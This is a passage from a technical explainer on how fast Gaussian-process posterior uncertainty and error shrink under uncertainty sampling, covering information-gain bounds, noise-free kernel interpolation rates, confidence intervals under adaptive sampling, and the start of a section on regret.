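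*Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) derives similar bounds for several less common kernels, including the rational-quadratic kernel, from how fast each kernel's spectral density falls with frequency. Janz and colleagues also cover kernels between the Matérn and the squared exponential, for which γ_T grows like a power of log T.

### What dimension costs

Putting the growth of γ_T into the main bound and taking the square root gives the worst-case uncertainty itself. For a Matérn kernel and a fixed noise level, it falls at least as fast as a constant times

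T^(−ν/(2ν+d)).

With the older bounds on γ_T, this rate held only up to a power of log T. To halve the guaranteed uncertainty, the learner has to multiply the number of measurements by 2^(2+d/ν):

| Dimensions | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 64 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 406 | 64 |

A rough count explains the formula. Suppose the standard deviation has to fall to ε everywhere. The readings must be close enough together to capture the function's variation to within ε, which for a Matérn kernel means a spacing of about ε^(1/ν). A d-dimensional domain has about (1/ε)^(d/ν) cells of that width, and each cell needs about λ²/ε² readings to average out the noise, so the total is proportional to (1/ε)^(2+d/ν). The 2 in the exponent comes from averaging out noise, which is necessary even when there is only one number to estimate,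 and the d/ν comes from not knowing the function between the readings.

No other way of choosing the points can improve the exponent. Vakili and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a lower bound by Scarlett and others, which shows that with a Matérn kernel, any method needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) noisy measurements to find a point whose value is within ε of the maximum. If a fixed plan of measurements made the worst-case uncertainty fall at a faster power of T, it would find such a point with fewer measurements than the bound requires.

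For the squared exponential kernel, the guaranteed uncertainty falls like the square root of (log T)^(d+1)/(T (log log T)^d). In the long run, halving it takes only about four times the data, however many dimensions there are. Srinivas and colleagues write that the kernel's smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality", which is the rapid growth in a problem's difficulty as the number of dimensions increases.

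That is true in the limit, but T may have to be very large before the bound is useful. A bound above 1 is useless here because the prior variance is at most 1. In ten dimensions, with all constants set to 1, (log T)¹¹/T stays below 1 only once T exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁷. The sharper rate, which includes log log T, lowers this threshold to about 10¹⁰.

The slow start reflects the difficulty of covering a high-dimensional domain, not just a weakness of the proof. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides ten lengthscales long, a ball with a radius of three lengthscales fills about 1/66,000 of the volume, so with fewer than 66,000 measurements some location is more than three lengthscales from all of them. Under the squared exponential kernel, the function's value there has a correlation of at most about 0.01 with its value at any measured point. The rates describe what happens once the measurements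 have covered the domain, and in high dimensions few experiments can make enough measurements to do that.

### A bound from nearby readings

The bounds so far concern the worst location and assume that the learner follows the rule. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, take a more local approach that works for any set of readings. Suppose the covariance depends only on distance and falls as the distance grows. Write k(ρ) for the covariance at distance ρ, and suppose n readings lie within distance ρ of x. Then

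σ²_T(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + λ²/n).

The right-hand side equals the variance that would remain if all n readings came from one spot at distance ρ from x. The temperature sensors from earlier have a lengthscale of 5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 1 degree and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. With ten readings within a metre of x, the standard deviation at x is at most 0.25 degrees. A hundred readings reduce this bound to 0.20 degrees, and further readings at the same distance barely lower it.

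This bound is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing γ_T, but it ignores how readings on different sides of x complement each other. For evenly spread readings and a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, it shrinks at a rate of only T^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the guaranteed uncertainty then takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and 4,096 times as much in ten, compared with 5.3 and 64 times under the information bound. The bound is more useful for getting a guarantee at a particular location from existing data than for planning a budget.

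### A sharper lemma for precise instruments

The main bound is loose for precise instruments. A unit of information removes much less variance when little variance remains, but the bound's second step replaces the curve relating the two with a straight line, which in effect assumes that every unit removes the same amount. For a variance s well below λ², the gain log(1 + s/λ²) is about s/λ², so s is about λ² times the gain. The straight line gives 1/log(1 + 1/λ²) times the gain instead. At λ² = 0.01, that multiplier is 0.22, while about 0.01 would be enough for such small variances.

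Iwazaki and Takeno fix this by treating the few uncertain measurements separately. They prove that, once T is at least 6γ_T,

max σ_T(x) ≤ (4/T) √(λ² T γ_T).

The proof starts by counting the measurements at points where the standard deviation was still above λ. Each adds at least ½ log 2 ≈ 0.347 to the total gain, because σ²/λ² is above 1. The total gain is at most γ_T, so there are fewer than 3γ_T such measurements. Iwazaki and Takeno take this counting lemma from 2024 work by Flynn and Reeb.

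If T is at least 6γ_T, the uncertain measurements make up at most half of the total. For each of the others, σ²/λ² is at most 1, so σ² ≤ 2λ² log(1 + σ²/λ²). Their variances therefore sum to at most 4λ²γ_T, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their standard deviations sum to at most 2√(λ²Tγ_T).

The final worst-case uncertainty is no larger than any measured standard deviation, so it is no larger than the average over this group. The group has at least T/2 members, so dividing the sum of its standard deviations by T/2 gives the lemma.

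The lemma gives a smaller limit than the main bound only when λ² is below about 0.038, that is, when the noise standard deviation is below about a fifth of the prior's. In the three rooms, where λ² = 0.1, the lemma first applies after 42 measurements. After 60, it limits the worst-case standard deviation to 0.45, whereas the main bound gives 0.32 and the actual value is 0.07. But if the noise standard deviation is a hundredth of the prior's, the lemma's limit is about 12 times smaller than the main bound's, provided T is large enough for the lemma to apply.

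The result also extends to noise that changes from one measurement to the next, as when some sensors are better than others. If measurement t has a known noise variance λ_t², then λ²T in the formula becomes the sum of the λ_t², and T must be at least 8γ_T. Here γ_T is the maximum information gain for that sequence of noise levels.

Combined with the growth rate from Janz and colleagues, the lemma shows how precision trades off against quantity. For a Matérn kernel, γ_T grows like (T/λ²)^(d/(2ν+d)), so the worst-case uncertainty is at most a constant times

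(λ²/T)^(ν/(2ν+d)).

This guarantee depends on λ² and T only through the ratio λ²/T, so halving the sensors' noise standard deviation improves it as much as taking four times as many readings. This is expected, since averaging four readings at the same spot also halves the noise.

Better sensors improve the guarantee only up to a point, because γ_T grows as the noise shrinks, and eventually 6γ_T exceeds T. For a Matérn kernel this happens when λ² falls below roughly T^(−2ν/d). With 100 readings in two dimensions and ν = 5/2, the threshold is a noise standard deviation of about 0.003 times the prior's, ignoring constants and logarithms. Below that threshold, the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the gaps between measured points.

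## How fast uncertainty shrinks without noise

Many computer simulations return the same output whenever they are given the same input, so there is no noise to average out, and all the remaining uncertainty lies between the measured points. The information argument gives no useful bound in this case, because as λ² goes to zero, the information from each new point goes to infinity and the main bound on the largest variance tends to 1, which is just the prior variance. Approximation theorists found the noise-free rate with a geometric argument instead.

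### The power function

Without noise, the posterior mean μ_T passes through all T readings. Approximation theorists call it the kernel interpolant and measure its accuracy by its power function P_T(x), the largest error |f(x) − μ_T(x)| over all functions f of norm at most 1.

P_T(x) equals the posterior standard deviation σ_T(x), even though its definition involves no probability. The proof uses the inner product of the kernel's Hilbert space, which works like the dot product of two vectors. The inner product of f with the bump k(·, x) is f(x). A reading at x₁ therefore gives the component of f along the bump at x₁, and the interpolant is the projection of f onto the subspace spanned by the bumps at the measured points.

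Now split the bump at x into its projection onto that subspace and a remainder r at right angles to it. The inner product of f with the projection is μ_T(x), so the error f(x) − μ_T(x) is the inner product of f with r. That is at most ‖f‖‖r‖, and it reaches this limit when f points in the same direction as r. So P_T(x) is the length of r. Santin, Wittwar and Haasdonk (2018), in *Greedy regularized kernel interpolation*, derive the matrix form,

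P_T(x)² = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ c(x),

which is the posterior variance with λ² = 0. It follows that

|f(x) − μ_T(x)| ≤ B σ_T(x)

at every x, for every function of norm at most B. Halving the worst-case uncertainty halves the guaranteed error for all of these functions at once.

In the three-room example, noise-free readings in both end rooms leave a standard deviation of 0.60 in the middle room. Suppose the true function is the one with norm 1 that is zero in both end rooms and 0.60 in the middle. Both readings are then zero, so the interpolant is zero everywhere and its error in the middle room is 0.60, equal to the standard deviation.

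### The proof by Kolmogorov width

*Convergence rate of the data-independent P-greedy algorithm in kernel-based approximation* (Santin and Haasdonk, 2018) derives a convergence rate from this geometry. Each location x is represented by its bump k(·, x). When k(x, x) = 1, every bump has length 1, so the domain becomes a curved sheet on a sphere in an infinite-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two bumps is the prior correlation between the function's values at those two locations. For a squared exponential kernel, bumps one lengthscale apart meet at about 53 degrees, and bumps three lengthscales apart are almost perpendicular.

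After n measurements, the uncertainty at x is the distance from the bump at x to the subspace spanned by the n measured bumps. Uncertainty sampling finds the bump farthest from this subspace and adds it to the measured set.

The Kolmogorov width, w_n, is the smallest that the largest distance from any bump to an n-dimensional subspace can be, over all choices of subspace. The subspace doesn't have to come from measurements, so w_n is never larger than the worst-case uncertainty of the best n-point design. Bounds for evenly spread points were already known, and they give an upper bound on w_n.

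It remains to show that the uncertainty shrinks about as fast as w_n when bumps are added one at a time. The n measured bumps are the edges of an n-dimensional slanted box. Its volume is the length of the first bump, times the distance of the second from the line through the first, times the distance of the third from the plane through the first two, and so on. Each factor is the uncertainty at a measured point just before it was measured. If some m-dimensional subspace passes close to every bump, the box is thin in all but m directions, so its volume is small. Under uncertainty sampling the factors never increase, so the latest one is at most the nth root of the volume.

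DeVore, Petrova and Wojtaszczyk had made this precise in 2013 for greedy methods in general. Write s_n for the worst-case uncertainty after n measurements. For even n, their theorem implies

s_(2n)² ≤ 2 s_n w_(n/2).

Suppose w_n ≤ C n^(−a) for all n, and s_n ≤ C′ n^(−a) for some particular n. The inequality then gives s_(2n) ≤ C′ (2n)^(−a), provided C′ is at least 2^(1+3a) C. Repeating the step extends the bound to 4n, 8n and so on, so s_n falls at the same rate as w_n. Santin and Haasdonk recognised that uncertainty sampling is exactly this greedy method, applied to the set of bumps.

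The proof also works if the learner can measure only at some of the locations, such as a finite list of candidates. A subset of the bumps can't have a larger width than the full set, so the same rate holds, but only for the uncertainty at those locations.

### The rates, and what they replaced

Santin and Haasdonk describe smoothness by the order β of the matching Sobolev space, a space of functions with β derivatives. For a Matérn kernel, β is ν + d/2, so their rate n^(−β/d + 1/2) becomes n^(−ν/d). They assume β is a whole number, a restriction that later papers drop. For the squared exponential kernel, the worst-case uncertainty is at most a constant times exp(−c n^(1/d)), for some positive c.

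The previous result, from the 2005 paper by De Marchi, Schaback and Wendland that introduced P-greedy, was a rate of n^(−1/d) for any kernel with two continuous derivatives, with no faster rate for smoother kernels. The table shows the factor by which the number of measurements must grow to halve the guaranteed uncertainty when ν = 5/2.

| Dimensions | 2005 bound, no noise | Santin and Haasdonk, no noise | Bound with noise |
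|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |

The noise-free factor is 2^(d/ν), exactly a quarter of the noisy one. The rough count of cells from the noisy case still applies, but each cell now needs only one reading.

Under the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, every new measurement multiplies the bound by a constant below 1. The bound shrinks much more slowly in high dimensions. If the leading constant is 1, reaching a bound of 0.01 in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many measurements as reaching 0.1, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

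Because uncertainty sampling chooses points one at a time, it may need more of them than an evenly spread design to guarantee the same uncertainty. For a Matérn kernel, the theorem's upper bound is 2^(5+d/ν) times as many, or about 42 times in one dimension with ν = 5/2. For the squared exponential kernel, the factor is roughly 2^(d+2). These bounds come from the proof, and nothing suggests that the strategy needs this many extra points in practice.

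### What an unmeasured gap costs

Even choosing all n points jointly cannot improve on the exponent for Matérn kernels. Any n points in d dimensions leave an empty ball whose radius h is at least some constant times n^(−1/d). Under a Matérn kernel, a function of norm 1 that is zero outside this ball can reach a height of about h^ν at its centre. All the readings of this function are zero, so the interpolant is zero and the error at the centre is about h^ν. The worst-case uncertainty is therefore at least of order n^(−ν/d). Wenzel, Santin and Haasdonk (2019) proved this lower bound in *A novel class of stabilized greedy kernel approximation algorithms*.

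Santin and Haasdonk ran uncertainty sampling on the unit ball in one, two and three dimensions, with about 10,000 candidate points and at most 1,000 measurements. With the squared exponential kernel, the uncertainty fell as the theorem predicts. With two kernels of finite smoothness, it appeared to fall faster than the theorem's rate by a factor of n^(−1/2), and they suggested that the theorem might not be sharp. The later lower bound rules out such a gain in the long run. A thousand points are probably too few to determine the exponent, especially on a grid, where the algorithm never evaluates the uncertainty between grid points.

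### The points spread over the whole domain

The same argument shows that the measurements spread out evenly. A gap of radius h means an uncertainty of at least about h^ν, but after n steps of uncertainty sampling the uncertainty is at most of order n^(−ν/d). So h is at most of order n^(−1/d), the smallest order possible. De Marchi and colleagues noticed this even spreading in 2005. Santin and Haasdonk proved it up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. In their 2019 paper, Wenzel and colleagues removed the loss and showed that no two measured points are much closer together than n^(−1/d).

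The learner thus leaves no region alone for long, which becomes a serious problem once some measurements can do harm.

The argument about gaps doesn't work for the squared exponential kernel. Its functions are so smooth that any that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere, so none can be nonzero only inside the gap. Santin and Haasdonk think it plausible that the points still fill the domain at some polynomial rate, but leave the question open.

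A grid would shrink uncertainty at the same rate, since uncertainty sampling ends up spreading its points evenly anyway. Avesani, Iske and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy multiscale kernel algorithms*, show that thinning N candidates to an evenly spread subset takes a number of operations roughly proportional to N. Choosing M points greedily, as uncertainty sampling does, takes on the order of NM² operations. With 10,000 candidates and 1,000 points, that is about ten billion operations, compared with some tens of thousands for thinning. Uncertainty sampling is still convenient, because it handles awkwardly shaped domains and the learner can stop after any number of measurements and have a good design.

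Rounding errors limit how far either design can reduce the uncertainty. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance table K is at most the square of the uncertainty at the last measured point just before it was measured. An uncertainty of 10⁻⁶ therefore means an eigenvalue of at most 10⁻¹², and ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about 16 digits. A common remedy is to put a small λ² into the formulas even though there is no noise. Santin and colleagues show that for kernels of finite smoothness the error is then at most a constant times (h^ν + λ)‖f‖, so the error may stop shrinking once h^ν falls below λ. Avesani and colleagues instead build the approximation in layers, each with a shorter lengthscale than the last.

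### Getting the rate from information gain after all

Iwazaki and Takeno recovered almost the same rate for Matérn kernels without using Kolmogorov widths. Their lemma for precise instruments applies only when the noise variance is positive, so they use a fictional variance λ². For a fixed set of points, raising λ² never lowers the posterior variance, so the true, noise-free uncertainty is no larger than the uncertainty computed from the same points with the fictional noise.

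As long as T is at least 6γ_T, the lemma's bound on the latter is at most 4λ/√6, or about 1.6λ. The learner can make λ as small as that condition allows, which for a Matérn kernel is about T^(−ν/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. The worst-case uncertainty therefore falls at that rate too.

For noise-free measurements, this result adds nothing to Santin and Haasdonk's theorem. It has an extra power of log T for Matérn kernels with ν above 1/2. For the squared exponential kernel it is weaker, with roughly T^(1/(d+1)) in the exponent instead of T^(1/d). Iwazaki and Takeno hoped to close that gap with a better bound on γ_T. But Janz and colleagues have since shown that, at a fixed noise level, γ_T grows almost as fast as the bound Iwazaki and Takeno used, so the loss probably comes from the information argument.

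The corollary also holds when the noise is small but not zero, as in a simulation whose solver stops slightly early. The same lemma covers ordinary noise, so bandit theorists can use one method of proof for the whole range from noise-free to noisy measurements.

### Does it help to follow the residual?

Uncertainty sampling ignores the observed values, which seems wasteful if the function is flat in most places and steep in a few. The opposite extreme is to choose the point where the current error, or residual, |f(x) − μ_n(x)| is largest. Approximation theorists call this f-greedy. Wenzel, Santin and Haasdonk (2021), in *Analysis of target data-dependent greedy kernel algorithms*, study a family of rules between the two, which choose the point that maximises

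|f(x) − μ_n(x)|^θ · σ_n(x)^(1−θ).

Setting θ = 0 gives uncertainty sampling, and θ = 1 gives f-greedy. They proved that for θ between 0 and 1, following the residual multiplies the error bound by n^(−θ/2), up to a power of log n for kernels of finite smoothness. *On the optimality of target-data-dependent kernel greedy interpolation* (Santin, Wenzel and Haasdonk, 2023) removed the logarithm for these kernels. *Refined rates of convergence for target-data dependent greedy generalized interpolation* (2026) extends the result to differential equations. The bounds apply to the lowest value that the largest error reaches between steps n + 1 and 2n, because this error can rise from one step to the next.

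For a Matérn kernel, f-greedy thus achieves a rate of n^(−ν/d − 1/2). The extra factor of n^(−1/2) doesn't depend on the dimension, so it helps most where uncertainty sampling is slowest. With ν = 5/2 in ten dimensions, halving the error bound takes 2.5 times as many points with f-greedy, instead of 16 times as many with uncertainty sampling. In one dimension, it takes 1.26 times as many instead of 1.32.

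The gain comes from the fact that the squared norm of the interpolant can never exceed ‖f‖². Each new point adds (r_n/σ_n)² to that squared norm, where r_n is the residual at the point. Over n steps, the average of these terms is at most ‖f‖²/n, so a typical residual at a chosen point is at most σ_n‖f‖/√n. Under f-greedy, the residual at the chosen point is the largest error anywhere, so the factor of 1/√n applies to the error across the whole function. Under uncertainty sampling, a small residual at the chosen point is no evidence that the error is small elsewhere.

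In one example from their 2021 paper, Wenzel and colleagues approximated x^0.51 between 0 and 1 with a kernel whose interpolant joins neighbouring readings by straight lines. Uncertainty sampling spreads its points evenly, which leaves too few near 0, where the function rises very steeply. Its error fell like n^(−1/2) for n points, while the error of f-greedy fell like n^(−2), the fastest rate that any choice of points allows. At these rates, taking a hundred times as many points reduces the error 10-fold with uncertainty sampling and 10,000-fold with f-greedy.

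For other functions there is nothing to gain. Santin, Wenzel and Haasdonk show this for x(1 − x) with a similar kernel, where evenly spaced points are the best possible. There f-greedy keeps halving the longest interval, and its error stays between one and four times the lowest possible error.

However, f-greedy is unsuitable for choosing experiments, because the learner must already know f at every candidate point to find the largest residual. That is reasonable when compressing a large data set into a small model. F-greedy also works for differential equations, because one can check how well an approximate solution satisfies the equation at any point without knowing the true solution. *Kernel-based Greedy Approximation of Parametric Elliptic Boundary Value Problems* (2025) notes that convergence in that setting doesn't require the points to become dense everywhere. A learner who can see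 that the residual is small in some region doesn't need to measure there.

A learner that sees only its own readings cannot guarantee the extra n^(−1/2) for all functions of norm at most B. If every reading is zero, a deterministic rule always measures the same n points, and for some function in this class that is zero at all of them, the learner's error is still of order n^(−ν/d). So a design fixed in advance already has the best possible worst-case exponent. Observed values can still help with particular functions. For x^0.51, a learner could notice from its first few readings that the function changes fastest near 0 and take more measurements there. Uncertainty sampling with a fixed kernel never makes this adjustment.

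## From variance to actual error

A small posterior variance does not guarantee a small error. In the 30-degree server room from earlier, a single sensor reading of 30 moves the estimate only from 20 to 28 degrees. The posterior standard deviation is 0.45 degrees, so the remaining 2-degree error is 4.5 posterior standard deviations.

To bound the actual error, the learner needs a confidence multiplier β^(1/2) large enough that f(x) lies within μ_T(x) ± β^(1/2) σ_T(x) with high probability. Its size depends on whether f is a random draw or a fixed function.

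### If the function is a random draw

In the Bayesian interpretation, f(x) given the readings is Gaussian with mean μ_T(x) and standard deviation σ_T(x). A Gaussian variable lands more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2), so f(x) is within √(2 log(1/δ)) σ_T(x) of μ_T(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the multiplier of σ_T(x) is 2.45. The exact value is 1.96, but the formula is easier to extend.

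This covers one location. For N locations, Srinivas and colleagues use the union bound: the probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Allowing each location a failure probability of δ/N gives a multiplier of

√(2 log(N/δ)).

This multiplier is 3.7 for the 46 sensors in the Berkeley network and 5.8 for a million locations. The union bound makes the intervals wider than necessary, because intervals at neighbouring locations tend to fail together, but the logarithm keeps the excess small. If the intervals must hold after every reading, δ must also be divided among the steps, which raises the multiplier for the 46 sensors to about 5.8 at step 100.

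Once the readings are known, the distribution of f(x) is the same whether the learner planned all the measurement locations in advance or chose each one based on earlier results.

A continuous domain has infinitely many locations, so the union bound alone gives nothing. The remedy is a fine grid that exists only in the proof. The union bound covers the grid points, and a limit on how fast everything can change covers the gaps between them. Lederer and colleagues give a version that one can compute. If every location is within distance τ of one of N grid points, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every x in the domain,

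|f(x) − μ_T(x)| ≤ √(2 log(N/δ)) σ_T(x) + (L_μ + L_f) τ + √(2 log(N/δ) L_v τ).

Here L_f, L_μ and L_v limit how fast f, the posterior mean and the posterior variance can change per unit of distance. In a square room with 10-metre sides, τ = 1 cm requires about 500,000 grid points and gives a multiplier of 5.7 for δ = 0.05. Reducing τ to 1 mm raises the multiplier only to 6.4 and shrinks the two extra terms by factors of about 10 and 3. A crude estimate of the three limits therefore does little harm, because a finer grid can offset the error.

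The grid step requires functions drawn from the Gaussian process to have bounded slope with high probability. This requirement rules out the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. The condition Srinivas and colleagues use holds for Matérn kernels with ν above 2.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Optimization* (Tuo and Wang, 2020) gives a guarantee for noise-free measurements that doesn't require a grid. Its multiplier grows with √(log(e σ₀/σ_T(x))), where σ₀ is the prior standard deviation. Where measurements have reduced the standard deviation to 1% of its prior value, this factor is 2.4. It multiplies a term that depends on the dimension, the size of the domain and an unknown constant. Tuo and Wang recommend setting that constant to 1 based on simulations, so in practice the guarantee is partly empirical.

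### If the function is fixed

In the fixed-function reading, Vakili and colleagues start from the fact that the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings, μ_T(x) = Σ z_i y_i. The weights z_i are the entries of (K + λ²I)⁻¹c(x), so they depend on the locations but not on the readings. Since y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, the error is

f(x) − μ_T(x) = [f(x) − Σ z_i f(x_i)] − Σ z_i ε_i.

The bracket is the error these weights would produce with noise-free readings, and the last sum is the noise that enters the estimate. Vakili and colleagues show that the posterior variance splits in the same way:

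σ²_T(x) = W(x)² + λ² Σ z_i²,

where W(x) is the largest noise-free error |g(x) − Σ z_i g(x_i)| over all functions g of norm at most 1.

The proof resembles the one for the power function. W(x) is the length of the difference between the bump at x and the weighted sum of the bumps at the measured points. Write z for the list of weights. Squaring the length gives

W(x)² = k(x, x) − 2zᵀc(x) + zᵀKz.

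By definition (K + λ²I)z = c(x), so zᵀKz = zᵀc(x) − λ² Σ z_i². Substituting this leaves the posterior variance minus λ² Σ z_i².

In the single-sensor example, the variance at the sensor is 0.2, of which 0.04 is W² and 0.16 comes from noise. Five metres away the variance is 0.71, of which 0.65 is W² and 0.06 comes from noise. Since W is 0.2 at the sensor, the estimate of a temperature field of norm 10 can be off there by up to 2 degrees, and in the server room it was off by exactly 2 degrees.

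The confidence interval takes two more steps.

1. If f has norm at most B, the noise-free error is at most B·W(x), and so at most B σ_T(x).
2. Let R be the noise scale, meaning that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. If the errors are independent of each other and of the weights, Σ z_i ε_i has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R √(Σ z_i²). By the decomposition, this is at most R σ_T(x)/λ.

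Hence, at any one location, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f(x) ≤ μ_T(x) + (B + (R/λ) √(2 log(1/δ))) σ_T(x),

and the matching lower limit also holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For both at once, δ/2 replaces δ. With R = 0 the multiplier is B again, as in the noise-free case.

Each of the two steps uses the full σ_T(x) in its bound, although W² and the noise term add up to only σ²_T(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore lets us reduce the multiplier to √(B² + 2(R/λ)² log(1/δ)). With B = 2, R = λ and δ = 0.05, this lowers it from 4.4 to 3.2.

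Vakili and colleagues also cover noise with somewhat heavier tails, such as the Laplace noise that engineers add to data to protect privacy. For small δ, the noise term then grows like log(1/δ) instead of √log(1/δ).

### Why it matters how the learner chose the points

The second step fails if the weights depend on the errors. Suppose a learner measures one room until the interval for that room no longer contains 20 degrees, then spends the rest of the budget elsewhere. If the true temperature is 20 degrees, random errors will almost surely push the interval off it eventually. With a large enough budget, an interval with any fixed multiplier is then almost certain to be wrong, because the learner stops measuring the room as soon as the errors make the interval miss the true temperature.

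Uncertainty sampling can't do this, because it chooses its locations without using the readings. But the locations do depend on the readings if the learner uses those readings to re-estimate the lengthscale along the way, or stops early because the map looks good.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove an interval that allows each location to depend on all earlier readings. They set λ² just above 1. For a general λ, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, give the multiplier, which in the notation used here is

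B + (R/λ) √(2(γ_T + log(1/δ))).

The maximum information gain γ_T appears because the error bound must hold however the learner uses past measurements to choose the next one. With λ = R = 1, the quantity exp(Σ g(x_t) ε_t − ½ Σ g(x_t)²) has an expected value of at most 1 for any fixed function g, however the learner picks x_t from the past. Chowdhury and Gopalan average it over functions g drawn from the Gaussian process. The average limits the combined size of the errors in all directions at once, but introduces a factor √det(I + K). The logarithm of that factor is the information gain of the measured points, which is at most γ_T.

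Their interval holds at all locations and after every reading, while the interval of Vakili and colleagues holds at one location after a fixed number of readings. A grid and a union bound can extend the second interval to all locations and every reading, widening it by only a logarithmic factor. The factor √γ_T in the first interval comes from letting the choice of locations depend on earlier readings.

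### Both intervals in the ring corridor

The ring corridor with smoothness order s = 2 allows an exact comparison. Suppose the average temperature is known, the norm bound is B = 5, and the noise has R = λ = 0.5. There is one sine wave and one cosine wave for each number of cycles m, so for evenly spread readings γ_T is very nearly the sum over m of log(1 + T m^(−4)/λ²).

If the learner chooses points without looking at the results, the multiplier for a two-sided bound with δ = 0.05 is 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 at a single location and 5 + 5.1 = 10.1 for 10,000 locations around the corridor at once. The table compares 10.1 with the multiplier for a learner that may use the readings to choose points.

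| Readings | γ_T | σ_T | Points chosen without looking | Points may depend on readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 0.15° | 10.1 (±1.5°) | 10.7 (±1.6°) |
| 10,000 | 54 | 0.028° | 10.1 (±0.28°) | 15.7 (±0.43°) |
| 1,000,000 | 187 | 0.0050° | 10.1 (±0.05°) | 24.5 (±0.12°) |

At 100 readings the multipliers hardly differ, and B makes up half of each. The difference grows only as γ_T grows. Chowdhury and Gopalan's interval was itself a large improvement on the 2009 interval of Srinivas and colleagues, √(2B² + 300 γ_T log³(T/δ)), which gives a multiplier of about 1,300 at 100 readings.

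For rough functions in many dimensions, the difference determines whether there is a useful guarantee. Under a Matérn kernel, σ_T shrinks like T^(−ν/(2ν+d)), while √γ_T grows like T^(d/(4ν+2d)). Their product, which sets the width of the adaptive interval, doesn't shrink when d is 2ν or more. With ν = 5/2, the adaptive interval therefore can't prove that the error goes to zero in five or more dimensions, whereas the interval for uncertainty sampling shrinks in any number of dimensions.

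### The largest error anywhere

To cover a continuous domain in the fixed-function reading, Vakili and colleagues again use a grid, now fine enough that f and μ_T each change by at most 1/√T between any location and the nearest grid point. The norm bound B limits how fast f can change. The posterior mean μ_T needs its own norm bound because it also contains noise. Its noise-free part has norm at most B, and the noise adds at most the length of the error vector divided by λ, which is of order R√T/λ. A grid whose number of points N grows like a power of T is therefore fine enough.

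Reserving half of δ for the norm of μ_T and half for the grid gives the following result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

max |f(x) − μ_T(x)| ≤ (B + (R/λ) √(2 log(4N/δ))) · max σ_T(x) + 2/√T,

where both maxima run over the whole domain. Since log N grows like d log T, the largest error is at most of order √(log T) times the worst-case uncertainty. For a Matérn kernel that is T^(−ν/(2ν+d)) √(log T).

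This bound holds for every function of norm at most B, provided that the kernel, B and R are correct and the locations don't depend on the errors. It applies to the map after T readings. For the bound to hold after every reading, the learner must divide δ among the steps, which adds another logarithm.

In the Bayesian reading, Lederer and colleagues prove a similar result about the limit. If the kernel is smooth enough and the posterior standard deviation falls everywhere somewhat faster than 1/√(log T), the largest error goes to zero with probability one, at the standard deviation's rate times √(log T). So a shrinking variance implies a shrinking error in both readings, with only an extra logarithmic factor. B appears only in the fixed-function bound.

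### Narrower intervals for learners who react

Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked in 2021 whether a power of log T could replace the √γ_T in the adaptive interval. In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that this is impossible for some kernels.

Their example has two coordinates, and its kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in one and a periodic kernel, like that of the ring corridor, in the other. The measurements go around the ring 20 times in a fixed order. At each step, the rule sets the linear coordinate from a weighted sum of the past errors, so noise from the many waves on the ring accumulates in a single number, the estimated slope. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a location fixed beforehand is then at least a constant times (B + (R/λ)√γ_T) posterior standard deviations.

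A learner could follow this rule without knowing f, because the rule subtracts a fixed guess of f from each past reading. In the example that guess is correct, so the differences are exactly the errors in the readings. An interval that must hold for every rule and every function of norm at most B has to allow for this case. The result leaves open whether a particular strategy could have a narrower interval, and whether √γ_T is necessary for a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone.

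Other recent work tries to keep the narrow interval while letting the learner react to earlier results. One way is to measure in batches and choose each batch before seeing any of its results. Hu and Simchi-Levi also point to a 2026 method by Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, which uses data thinning and applies to Gaussian noise. In its simplest form, data thinning draws an artificial error with the same variance as the real one, then adds it to the reading to make one copy and subtracts it to make another. The errors in the two copies are independent, so the learner can choose locations with one copy and compute intervals from the other. However, each copy has twice the noise variance of the original reading.

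*Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (2026) instead gives up the guarantee over the whole domain. It uses a central limit theorem to build an interval at a single location under adaptive sampling. This interval is eventually shorter than one derived from a bound for all locations, but its coverage is only asymptotic, so it isn't guaranteed after any particular number of readings.

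## Regret bounds for uncertainty sampling

Often the learner doesn't need the whole map, only one good location, such as the warmest place in a building or the machine setting with the highest output. Let x* be the location where f is highest. Bandit theorists call any shortfall from f(x*) regret, and they count it in two ways:

- **Simple regret** is f(x*) − f(x̂), where x̂ is the location the learner recommends after T measurements.
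- **Cumulative regret** is the sum of f(x*) − f(x_t) over all T measurements.

Simple regret measures only how far the final recommendation falls short of the best choice, so a reading in a cold room counts no more than one in a warm room. Vakili and colleagues give the example of tuning a machine learning model's settings before anyone uses it. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall from every measurement, which matters when tenants have to live with each heating setting that the learner tries. Neither measure accounts for harm that later gains can't make up for.

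Low cumulative regret implies low simple regret, because a learner that recommends one of its T measured locations at random has an expected simple regret equal to its cumulative regret divided by T. Uncertainty sampling shows that the converse is false, since it can achieve low simple regret without low cumulative regret.

### A bound for the final recommendation

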